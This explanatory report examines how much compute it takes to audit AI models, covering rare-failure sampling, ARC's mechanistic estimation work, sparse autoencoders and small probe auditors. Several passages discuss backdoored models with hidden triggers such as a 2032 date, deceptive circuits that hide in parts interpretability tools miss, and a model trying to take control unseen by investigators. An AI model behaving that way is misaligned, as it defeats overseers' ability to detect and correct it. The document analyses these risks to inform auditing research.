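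The search uses only failures to adjust its sampling distribution, so a round without any leaves the distribution unchanged. If a failure occurs once in a billion runs, the auditor will probably still be sampling from the original distribution when the compute runs out. Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and template that had too few failures to study.

A search can start without a failure if it follows a continuous signal, such as how close the model came to a particular output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) found that importance sampling with such searches beat methods that extrapolate from a small model's internal activations, and both beat plain sampling. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, searches over inputs often find no trigger and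 return an estimate of zero.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to forecast failures that don't appear in testing. It gives each query an elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a large deployment will include queries with higher probabilities than any in a small test.

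Jones and colleagues found that these extremes follow a regular pattern. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Then −log₁₀ Q(n) shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose Q(100) is 10^−6 and Q(1,000) is 10^−4, so that −log₁₀ Q(n) shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If that continues, it will be about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%. In practice, they fit a line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

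The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 test queries and simulated deployments of up to 90,000 queries. Its forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time with 900 test queries and 90,000 deployed ones. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

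The compute saved depends on how the auditor gets the elicitation probabilities. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. When Jones and colleagues counted any useful instructions, they had to sample 100 to 500 answers per query. At 100 answers each, a test of 1,000 queries takes 100,000 runs, so it saves compute only if the deployment is larger than that. Angell and colleagues showed that importance sampling can estimate the probabilities with fewer runs, and used those estimates to forecast the worst cases among held-out queries.

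The forecasts also assume that deployed queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but attackers who adapt to the model will violate this assumption. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to the 36.5 billion runs in the Llama example would take more than seven. They expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but it could fail on a planted backdoor. If one secret phrase triggers the behaviour and nothing similar does, the ten worst test queries contain no evidence of it.

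### The Verification Tax

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026), a preprint by an independent author, argues that better models are harder to audit. It covers calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is 90% confident in each of 1,000 answers and 800 are correct, the gap is ten percentage points. The calibration error is the average size of this gap over all the model's answers.

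Wang's main result is that, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the best possible estimate of the calibration error is off by about

(L × ε / m)^(1/3)

in the worst case. Here m is the number of examples with known correct answers, and ε is the share of answers the model gets wrong. L limits how quickly the gap can change as confidence changes. If L is 1, moving from 80% to 90% confidence can change the gap by at most ten points.

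Because the uncertainty shrinks with the cube root of the number of examples, halving it takes eight times as many, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has 14,042 questions. For a test of that size, with an error rate of 16% and L at 1.4, the formula gives an uncertainty of about 2.5 points for calibration. The uncertainty for accuracy is 0.6 points.

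Whether better models are harder to audit depends on the precision the auditor wants. If L is 1 and constants are ignored, the formula requires 100,000 examples to estimate calibration error to within one percentage point when the model is wrong 10% of the time, and 10,000 when it is wrong 1% of the time, so the better model is easier to audit. The order reverses under the standard Wang has in mind, an uncertainty no larger than the error rate itself, which takes 100 examples for the worse model and 10,000 for the better one.

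Wang also finds that no method can detect a calibration error as large as the error rate when m × ε, the expected number of wrong answers in the test, is below about 1. This is essentially the rule of three again, since a test too small to contain a mistake gives little information about mistakes.

If the auditor can choose which confidence levels to test, Wang claims that the uncertainty falls to about √(ε/m), which does not depend on L. With L at 2.5, ε at 16% and 10,000 examples, Wang puts the gain at about five times, though the two formulas give about 8.5. More seriously, the proof assumes that L prevents the gap from staying near zero over more than a narrow range of confidence levels. L only limits how fast the gap changes, so the gap could stay near zero everywhere. Choosing which levels to test did help on MMLU for the three models that Wang tested, so the gain may be real for many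 models even though the general claim lacks a proof.

According to the preprint, evaluation without correct answers provides "exactly zero information about calibration", however much compute the evaluator has. The proof uses two hypothetical cases in which the model receives the same questions and gives the same answers with the same confidence, but that confidence is justified in only one case. An evaluator who never learns the correct answers can't tell the cases apart, so they must be badly wrong about calibration in one of them.

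The proof is a sound reason not to trust such an evaluator without a further assumption, but a judge model can still be useful. The proof treats the correct answers as if they could be anything. A judge that can multiply can compute that 35 × 43 is 1,505 and mark a different answer wrong without a label. An auditor can measure how far to trust the judge on harder questions by testing it on a sample with known answers.

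These results are measured in labelled examples, and labelling an example may cost much more than running the model on it. None of them implies that the auditor needs more FLOP than the model.

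## Estimating a model's behaviour from its weights

An auditor who can read a model's weights may be able to calculate its failure rate instead of estimating it by sampling, which requires running the model until failures occur. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works mainly on such calculations, and its researchers have conjectured how much compute the calculations need for a model of any size.

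The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts with a program that inspects a model's outputs and reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold. Each condition holds on one run in a million. If the structure of the weights makes the conditions independent, the auditor can multiply the three rates to get a catastrophe rate of 10^-18. Measuring the three rates takes about three million runs, while waiting for a catastrophe takes about 10^18. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama and runs of 1,000 tokens, three million runs take 0.007% of the training compute, and 10^18 runs take 22 million times as much compute as training.

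The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. Suppose that whatever causes the first condition also causes the other two one time in a thousand. The true rate is then about one in a billion, which is a billion times the estimate, and the auditor would almost certainly not detect the error in three million runs. The auditor therefore has to use the weights to establish that the conditions are independent.

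*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until its input indicates that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour in a test, an auditor would have to forge documents from 2032 with no inconsistency that the model could detect. But the model might have three neurons that each respond to a different sign of the date. An analysis of the weights could then show what happens when all three are active, even if nobody knows which inputs activate them.

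In 2024, Wu and Hilton made an early attempt at such estimates on language models with one to four layers and about a million parameters. The "catastrophe" was that a particular word, such as "tree", came out as the most likely next token. Hilton explains that they picked words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method about as much compute as 100,000 runs of the model. Their best method based on activations split the final activations of each run into two parts and treated the parts as independent. They could then pair every first part with every second part, which gave ten billion combinations from 100,000 runs. The method did worse than importance sampling and used only the last layer of the model. ARC then turned to simpler networks and to the question of how good such estimates should be.

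### The matching sampling principle

ARC's answer is a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Let M be a network with weights θ, combined with a program that scores each output, so that a run ends in a number such as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The auditor wants the average score over random inputs. The principle holds that every network design has an estimator G, an algorithm that reads the weights, a tolerance ε and an explanation π of how the network works. For any weights, some explanation should exist that satisfies these conditions at every tolerance:

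- The length of π is at most a constant times the length of θ.
- G takes at most a constant times Time(M)/ε², where Time(M) is the compute of one run.
- G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the score.
- G is mechanistic, which means that it deduces the average from the network's structure.

If ε is 0.01, G may use about as much compute as 10,000 runs. If half of all runs fail, the variance is 1/4 and the largest allowed error is half a percentage point, which is the typical error of 10,000 random runs. The principle therefore allows G the compute of 1/ε² runs, the same as sampling, and does not by itself guarantee a saving. Time(M) also includes the scoring program. ARC suggests that a group of advanced AI models could investigate each output for signs of catastrophe, in which case one scored run would take far more compute than producing the output alone.

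ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on the hardest networks will do far better on ordinary trained ones, which have more structure to exploit. Its example of a hard case is a function that ignores 90 of its 100 input bits and gives an effectively random answer for each of the 1,024 settings of the other 10. The explanation identifies the 10 bits that matter. With enough compute for 512 runs, the estimator can check half of the settings and assume that the others split evenly, which is only slightly better than sampling. With enough for 1,024 runs, it can check them all and get the exact average.

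As stated, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the average. ARC closes the loophole by giving the network a second input, the context, which is drawn at random after the explanation is fixed. The estimator must then be accurate on average over contexts. A context of 100 bits has about 10^30 possible values, each with its own average, and a list of these averages would be far too long to count as an explanation. The explanation may still be as large as the network and just as unreadable, since only an algorithm has to use it. In most research on the insides of networks, explanations are meant for people to understand.

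The word "mechanistic" is harder to define. Sampling with an empty explanation already meets the conditions on length, compute and (on average) error, so the conjecture adds something new only by excluding sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic" that excludes it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of ARC's researchers, gives the working rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

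Suppose an estimator has only a crude argument that a network's average output is 0. It runs the network on 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2^n, because it may count only the inputs it has checked. If the network does output 1 everywhere, ARC expects that there is a short explanation, which the estimator needs before it can answer 1. The same rule applies inside the network, so the estimator can't treat a correlation between two neurons on 100 samples as evidence that they are correlated on other inputs. This restriction is severe, but it suits an audit of a model that may behave well on exactly the inputs an auditor tries.

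Without a definition, nobody can prove or refute the general principle. Researchers can still take one kind of network, write an algorithm that clearly doesn't sample, and measure whether it performs as well as sampling with the same compute.

### Finding the explanation during training

An explanation is useless if finding it takes longer than trying every input. ARC therefore has a second version of the conjecture, "train and explain". For every training algorithm T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that uses at most a constant multiple of T's compute. E receives the same random choices as T, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, and builds the explanation as T builds the structure in the weights.

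ARC illustrates the constant with a value of one, which would add as much compute as training uses, and says this is well worth it to avoid catastrophe. The estimates themselves would add little. A tolerance of 0.001 allows them as much compute as a million runs, which is about 0.002% of the training compute in the Llama example. The conjecture would also hold if the constant were 30, but few developers would accept adding 30 times the training compute. Its important claim about growth is that the training ratio stays bounded as models get larger.

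In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives less than even odds to one of ARC's two main bets, that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it by training. He thinks the other, that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, is very likely true. His hope for the first bet comes from mathematics, where people who found surprising patterns by hand have usually managed to explain them by hand too. He says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training, and he puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

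The estimator can't check that the explanation is true, which is a further problem for an outside auditor. ARC accepts this because E is supposed to produce accurate explanations for the training run it tracks. If the estimator also had to verify the explanation, ARC would allow it more compute by a factor equal to the number of weights. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, matching the accuracy of a million runs would then take more than a million times the training compute. ARC doesn't expect anybody to be able to supply that much extra compute. An auditor who distrusts the developer would have to run E independently or check the developer's records of both training and explanation.

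### Following a distribution through a tiny network

ARC's main tool so far is cumulant propagation, which works out how the distribution of inputs changes as it passes through each layer. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, or bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

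A simple example is a network whose single input x comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Two units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The output is 1 if their sum exceeds 2, and 0 otherwise. The sum is the absolute value of x, so the true probability of a 1 is 4.6%, but the calculation doesn't use this shortcut.

1. **Means.** Each ReLU has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. If we treat the two as independent, their sum has a mean of 0.798 and a variance of 0.682. A Gaussian with these values exceeds 2 with probability 7.3%.
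2. **Covariances.** The two units are never positive at the same time, so the average of their product is 0 and their covariance is 0 − 0.399², or −0.159. This lowers the variance of the sum to about 0.36, and the estimate falls to 2.3%.
3. **Third-order cumulants.** The sum can't go below zero but has a long tail on the right, and its third cumulant is 0.218. The standard correction for this skew adds 2.7 percentage points, which brings the estimate to 5.0%.

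These steps use only the weights and the known distribution of x, without running the network on any input. Adding more terms doesn't always improve the estimate. A fourth-order correction gives 4.0%, slightly further from the true value than 5.0%. Higher-order corrections become more reliable in wide networks, where each unit adds up many small contributions and the total is already close to a Gaussian.

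### Wide networks with random weights

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested this on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The weights were random, as they are before training. Their algorithm estimates each network's average output over Gaussian inputs from its weights. They averaged the squared error of these estimates over many networks.

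The compute depends on how many orders of cumulants the algorithm tracks. In a network of width n, tracking the covariances alone takes roughly as much compute as n runs. Each further order multiplies this by about n, although storing the cumulants more compactly saves a factor of n from the third order on. Wu and colleagues prove that reaching a squared error of ε² takes compute proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling, so the saving grows in proportion to the width. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a small enough target error.

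In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient when it had four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. Doubling the depth can then multiply the squared error of a third-order estimate by eight, while sampling is equally accurate at any depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. It is not yet known whether any mechanistic method can match sampling in very deep networks, or in narrow ones at high accuracy.

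The results for rare events matter more to an auditor. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a test for whether its input exceeded 3, and estimated how often that happened. With about as much compute as 5,695 runs of the network, their method kept the relative error below 30% for events as rare as one in 570,000. A random sample of 5,695 runs would usually include no events that rare. The method beat all the alternatives until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

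The FLOP counts in these comparisons are somewhat low because they leave out repeated operations that better code could avoid. Small operations that add little to the counts also take up most of the running time.

The proof covers neither trained weights nor attention, so it does not apply to the largest Llama 3, which is a trained transformer. Depth would not obviously rule the method out for a random MLP of the same size. The model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so its ratio of depth to width is about half that of the four-layer test networks.

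### A contest between calculation and sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set up a public contest with the platform AIcrowd in 2026 to improve its methods for random networks. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, within a fixed FLOP budget. The organisers said in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

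That has not happened so far. The Phase 1 networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the budget was equivalent to about 65,000 runs. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. The organisers made the Phase 2 networks four times wider and half as deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026. When it opened, the organisers were still re-running the Phase 1 entries on unseen networks, so the public scores are provisional.

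*A technique census of Phase 1*, which one participant compiled with help from a language model, collects the published accounts of Phase 1 entries. In one entrant's tests at 32 layers, the error from tracking only means and covariances was about 40 times that of plain sampling. Another found that the gain from third-order cumulants fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32, and that the fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. Small errors in the means build up from layer to layer. The census doesn't cover the methods behind the best scores, because the leading teams published nothing.

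Some of the better published entries improved on sampling by choosing inputs more carefully. skye_nygaard (2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than the random-sampling reference, on a measure that rewards both low error and unused budget. According to the census, this entry ran the network on 66,048 evenly spread inputs. It still infers the average from the inputs it tries, although they aren't random. Other entrants combined the two approaches. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a Phase 2 entry that takes 75% of its answer from covariance propagation and 25% from sampling, and reports a score about 25% better than its baseline.

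A few months of failed attempts can't refute a conjecture that a good estimator exists. But the known mechanistic methods are outperformed at 32 layers, even though these networks ought to be among the easier cases because they have known, random weights and a simple input distribution.

### Small trained networks

The behaviour of trained networks is harder to estimate than that of random ones because training selects unusual weights, and estimates that are accurate for typical random weights can fail on these. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* collects trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters for researchers to practise on. The most studied ones take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

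The version for two numbers has ten parameters and must pick the smaller one. Its possible inputs form a plane, which the ReLUs divide into six regions. In four regions, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network scales the numbers differently by about one part in 2,000 when comparing them, so it errs only when they are almost equal. This gives an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

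Checking every region doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a network with 32 parameters, ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. The next network they studied closely has 432 parameters, about a billionth as many as the largest Llama 3. It takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what five of its 16 hidden neurons compute, such as the largest number so far, and built a better network by hand. But they could not use this knowledge to estimate the network's accuracy in a way that competes with sampling, and they say that doing so would be a major breakthrough.

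A commenter on Christiano's announcement claims to have calculated this network's accuracy exactly, but has kept the code private. The reported figure is identical to one estimated by sampling, which suggests that the calculation used the same samples.

ARC plans to divide the weights of larger networks into a random part, which cumulant propagation can handle, and a structured part that training selected. The explanation would describe the structured part. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the weights after that layer.

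Nobody yet knows what form the explanation should take in general. *A Mike's-Eye View* considers AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A very short program containing the rules, the training algorithm and a random seed fully describes its weights, but running that program takes as much compute as the original training. The explanation might therefore have to include a series of longer programs that run faster. ARC has not fully solved any non-trivial problem of this type, and the same researcher says that continued failure on simple examples would be a huge red flag.

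### Hidden structure and real inputs

The cryptographic results on backdoors apply to these methods too, because someone could scramble a network's weights so that no realistic analysis could make sense of them. ARC proposes watching the structure form during training, but this doesn't help an auditor who receives only the finished weights.

Cumulant propagation also needs an exact description of the input distribution, and no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. *A Mike's-Eye View* proposes learning the distribution from samples but analysing the model mechanistically. It argues that training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nobody has optimised the natural world in this way.

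Suppose a model's inputs are single numbers from a Gaussian with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, and the model fails whenever the input exceeds 3. If the true mean is 0, the failure rate is 0.135%. An auditor could count failures in a sample of inputs, or use the same sample to estimate the mean and calculate the failure rate from it. With a large sample, the calculation has a squared error nearly 70 times smaller, but the gain comes from assuming the inputs are Gaussian. If large inputs are more common than this assumption implies, the calculated rate will be too low however many inputs the auditor samples. The argument about nature also leaves out attackers, who do choose inputs to make a model fail.

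David Matolcsi, who has worked with ARC, published an earlier critique, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. *A Mike's-Eye View* responds only that much of what is now central to the programme came after that critique.

Even a perfect estimator would repeat the errors of the program that scores the outputs. ARC acknowledges that a model more capable than its catastrophe detector could find outputs that the detector wrongly passes. Christiano suggests estimating the probability that people investigating an incident would find something that looks horribly wrong. In replies to commenters, he says he expects this estimate to jump when a model starts trying to take control, unless the model can do so in a way that investigators would miss.

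## The cost of understanding a network's internal parts

Unlike the Alignment Research Center, most researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, want to explain to people what each part of a network does, so that an auditor can look for the parts that would cause trouble. A few years ago this work mainly took researchers' time, but it now also takes a lot of compute.

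### An estimate from 2020

In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020), Daniel Filan proposed that developers should inspect a trained network's mechanisms before deploying it to work out whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try. A commenter, apparently Rohin Shah, the founder of the *Alignment Newsletter*, objected that this would cost too much. A team at OpenAI had spent several years trying to understand a single image classifier, of a kind that cost about $50 to train. The commenter estimated the work at ten person-years, or $2.5 million at $250,000 a year, which is 50,000 times the training cost.

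The commenter also gave reasons to lower the factor. The $50 excludes the pay of the people who built the classifier, the trial runs needed to find good training settings, and the collection of the photographs. The commenter allowed a factor of at most two for each of the first two and perhaps ten for the photographs, which together would reduce 50,000 to 1,250. Ordinary code would also have cost more than $50 to run, but the commenter made no allowance for this because developers of expensive models already optimise their code.

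This ratio compares spending, and almost all of the larger sum is salaries, so it is weak evidence about FLOP. The team was also inventing its methods as it went, so a second classifier should take less time.

Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error falls as C^−0.05 when compute C is the limit, and as N^−0.08 when the number of parameters N is. Setting the two equal gives training compute proportional to N^(0.08/0.05), or N^1.6, so a network with ten times the parameters takes about 40 times as much compute to train. If the compute needed to understand a network grows in proportion to its parameters, it increases only tenfold, and the ratio of understanding compute to training compute falls by a factor of four. Starting from a ratio of 1,250, the two would be equal for a network about 145,000 times as large.

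Equating the two limits is a rough step, as the person who proposed it admitted. But if developers increase training data in proportion to parameters, the 6ND formula gives an exponent of 2, and the ratio would fall even faster.

The commenter accepted the exponent but doubted that understanding would grow only linearly, for several reasons:

- Linear growth requires a network that divides into parts people can study one at a time. Such divisions may be hard to find even where they exist.
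- Every description of a part leaves something out, and the gaps matter more as descriptions build on one another. Programmers presumably understand code they wrote entirely by themselves, and it still has bugs.
- A network that is better than people at a task may use concepts that people don't have.
- People know how to look at photographs, but many networks take inputs that are much less familiar.

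Filan replied that developers could retrain each part to fit its description more closely, and that specialists usually understand the inputs to their own systems. The commenter suspected that any description would have gaps, in which case the retraining would not work well. Both thought it was an open question whether the whole project was feasible.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have since automated much of the work. Their most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates another network's activations into a form that is easier to read. A single activation usually plays a part in representing many unrelated things, so looking at activations one by one reveals little. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each layer passes on 2,304 numbers per token. A sparse autoencoder turns them into a much longer list, of 16,384 numbers for example, almost all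 of which are zero. It then rebuilds the original numbers from that list:

- f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
- x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x stands for the activations, x̂ for the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and W and b for weights that the autoencoder learns. The function σ sets every number below a threshold to zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the number of nonzero entries in f(x)), so the autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations accurately from as few nonzero entries as possible. Researchers call the entries of f(x) latents. Ideally, each latent represents something a person can name, such as text about online scams.

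Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 of these autoencoders for *Gemma Scope*, on three sizes of Gemma 2, using 4 to 16 billion tokens for each autoencoder. This took over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, or about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Google DeepMind (2024) put the same work at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, the middle-sized model. That figure compares work on three models with the training of only one, and it leaves out the compute of a larger model whose predictions Gemma 2 9B learned from, so a fuller count would give a lower share.

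Together, the autoencoders have far more weights than the models they describe. One set for Gemma 2 2B has 78 autoencoders, one at each of three places in each of 26 layers. Each has 65,536 latents and about 300 million weights, so the set has nearly 24 billion weights, nine times as many as the model. But the autoencoders trained on 8 billion tokens and the model on 2 trillion, so the set took only about 4% of the model's training compute. Lieberum and colleagues trained most sets several times, with different limits on how many latents could be active at once, and this accounts for much of the total compute.

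For the same 6 × 10^22 FLOP, an auditor could run Gemma 2 9B on more than three billion prompts of 1,000 tokens. If none of them produced a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate on such prompts below about one in a billion. The autoencoders are therefore worth their compute only if they reveal things that billions of test runs would miss.

*Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's current release, covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data for it, roughly five times as much as for the first release, and trained more than a trillion parameters. If it again trained each parameter on 4 to 16 billion tokens, the 6ND formula gives 2.4 to 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 1% to 4% of the training compute of the largest Gemma 3, which Google trained on 14 trillion tokens.

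So the training ratio doesn't have to rise as models grow if autoencoders for larger models can be trained on the same amount of text, but it isn't clear that they can. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the release's technical paper, acknowledges that researchers have no agreed way to measure how good an autoencoder is. Autoencoders also introduce errors, and narrower ones miss some features that wider ones pick up. If larger models have more features, covering the same proportion of them will take wider autoencoders and probably more data.

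The same uncertainty makes savings in compute hard to judge. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes autoencoders for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Their decoders were trained on only 50 million tokens, though fitting some preliminary statistics took another pass over 500 million. Even 500 million is only an eighth of the smallest number of tokens used for Gemma Scope. But training on fewer tokens saves an auditor compute only if the resulting latents are as informative as those from autoencoders trained on more.

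### Naming latents and tracing circuits

A trained autoencoder produces a list of numbered, unnamed latents. Naming the more than 30 million latents in the first Gemma Scope would take one person 250 years of full-time work at a minute each, so researchers use language models to name them. McDougall and colleagues show a model some passages that activate a latent and some that don't, and ask it what the latent responds to. They then give a model this explanation and a shuffled list of passages, and ask which ones activate the latent. An explanation scores well if it leads to the right answers. Explanations of rarely active latents tend to score slightly better.

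Labelling the latents takes considerable compute but is feasible. If a 70-billion-parameter model reads and writes 5,000 tokens to label each latent, the 2N rule gives 7 × 10^14 FLOP per latent. Labelling 30 million latents would then take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the compute for training the autoencoders. Labelling only the latents that are active in some suspicious answer would take far less.

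Filan would not have accepted these labels as they stand, because he wanted a trusted algorithm to do the inspecting and ruled out machine-learning systems unless they had already been made transparent and verified. Scoring offers some protection against bad labels, but it tests each label only on collected passages, so a latent labelled "cooking" might also respond to a phrase that appears in none of them.

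Labels also don't show how latents combine to produce an answer. To find out, researchers use a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of a layer's MLP from the MLP's input. If they hold the attention pattern fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on another is linear, so a program can calculate how much each active latent contributed to the next token. The program then discards the latents that contributed little, and the rest form an attribution graph, a diagram of the circuit behind one prediction.

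Calculating the contributions to one latent takes a backward pass through the model, which uses about as much compute as a forward pass because it doesn't update the weights. A graph of 1,000 latents would have a run ratio of about 1,000. For a 1,000-token prompt and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, that is about five minutes on the chip in the earlier example. Tracing a million such prompts would take about 2% of the training compute. But if a person needed an hour to understand each graph, reading them all would take about 500 years of full-time work, so language models would have to do most of the reading.

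Spending more compute on training transcoders can make the graphs shorter. A model may spread one feature over several layers, and transcoders trained separately on each layer then represent it as several latents. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this by letting each latent contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones. McDougall and colleagues found that its graphs need fewer latents to account for the same share of a prediction. But it needs a separate set of weights for every pair of layers, and a 26-layer model has 351 such pairs, counting each layer with itself.

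Doubling a model's layers at the same width doubles its parameters, but gives its cross-layer transcoder about four times as many. The transcoder's training compute would also quadruple, but efficient code can skip the latents that are zero, which makes the growth roughly linear. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, their multi-layer tools cover just four layers. This gives some support to the commenter's doubt about linear growth, though more because of the memory these tools need than because of their FLOP.

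### How complete an explanation has to be

The estimate of 1,250 or 50,000 times the training compute was for understanding a whole network. People also disagree about how much of a network an auditor needs to understand.

Some researchers expect a full explanation of a model to be about as large as the model itself, even if the model divides neatly into parts. One person would need about 55,000 years of full-time work to read such an explanation of a 10-terabyte model. A language model could read it instead. If the reader is the same size as the target model, and the target was trained on 15 trillion tokens, one reading takes about 6% of the target's training compute. Writing the explanation would presumably take much more.

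Others reply that most audits don't need the full manual. To check for deception, an auditor might only have to find the circuits that produce it and detect when they are active. That might mean explaining 0.0001% of the network. This part of the manual would be 10 megabytes long, and one person could read it in three weeks.

 

Ten megabytes may be enough to describe a deceptive circuit, but ruling out deception requires searching everywhere one could be, including the part of the activations that the autoencoders do not reconstruct. Training an autoencoder on ordinary text also does not push it to form a latent for a trigger phrase that never occurs in that text, so a planted backdoor could be missing from the resulting description of the network.

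Coverage matters even more if the developer trains the model against what the tools find. If the tools explain 99% of a network, training can remove the deception they detect while leaving or creating deception in the remaining 1%. To remain reliable under such training, the tools may have to explain nearly the whole network.

Neel Nanda, who worked on both Gemma Scope releases, accepts an incomplete understanding of networks. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he says networks may be too complex for anyone ever to understand fully, and compares the field to biology, which achieves a great deal without the elegant laws of physics. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is more critical, arguing that companies and research institutes have put millions of dollars into the field over a decade and a half and that none of the findings have held up. If that is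 right, the compute figures for autoencoders describe an unfinished method, and nobody knows how much compute an explanation good enough for an audit would take.

### Training a network to be readable

A developer can also build the explanation into the model from the start. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes language models trained on text that the company had annotated with more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the model picks its next token, a module splits the model's internal state into these known concepts, concepts the model learned without annotations, and a remainder. The model's score for each possible token is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

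Guide Labs trained models over a thousandfold range of compute and tracked four measures:

- how accurately the module detects the known concepts
- how well it keeps known and discovered concepts apart
- how much of each prediction passes through concepts and not the remainder
- how closely the learned concepts match their human labels

All four measures improved with compute. Larger models mainly improved the first two, and more training data mainly improved the match with human labels. For a model with 8 billion parameters, three of the measures were close to the values predicted from the smaller models, and the fourth was better than predicted.

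These results come from a developer testing its own product, and they measure the module that the developer trained the models to use. They don't show that ordinary models become easier to understand as they grow. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested nine image models with human participants and found no such effect. The module also sits at the end of the network, so it can show that a prediction relied on the concept "medicine" but not how the earlier layers arrived at that concept.

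## Experiments with auditors weaker or smaller than the model

An auditor who can't explain how a network works may still recognise its bad answers. Researchers test this on models whose faults they already know, measuring how often auditors of different strengths find those faults. Some probes detect lies in models 100,000 times their size, while others that are 100 times larger than their target model do no better than guessing. An auditor's size often matters less than what it can see and how many known cases it can learn from.

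### Probes larger than their targets

For each of three audit tasks, Goyal and colleagues trained a probe for every combination of access, number of queries and probe size, and repeated this 64 times with different random choices.

In the first task, a classifier gives yes-or-no answers about members of two groups, and the auditor, a probe, estimates the gap between the groups' shares of yes answers. The layer widths of the 1,650 classifiers imply that each had 865 parameters, so most of the probes, with 500 to 200,000 parameters, were larger than the models they audited. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries (up to 100) cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internal activations cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the gap depends only on outputs, which the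 auditor already had access to.

Training these probes took far more compute than training the classifiers they audit. Training one for all five levels of access, including the search for good settings, took 1.5 GPU-hours on average, while training a classifier took about three and a half minutes on one processor core. The same probe can audit any number of similar classifiers, so the compute per audit falls as it audits more of them. An auditor could instead skip the probe and count the classifier's answers. With 50 queries per group, counting has a standard error of at most 0.1 and takes almost no compute.

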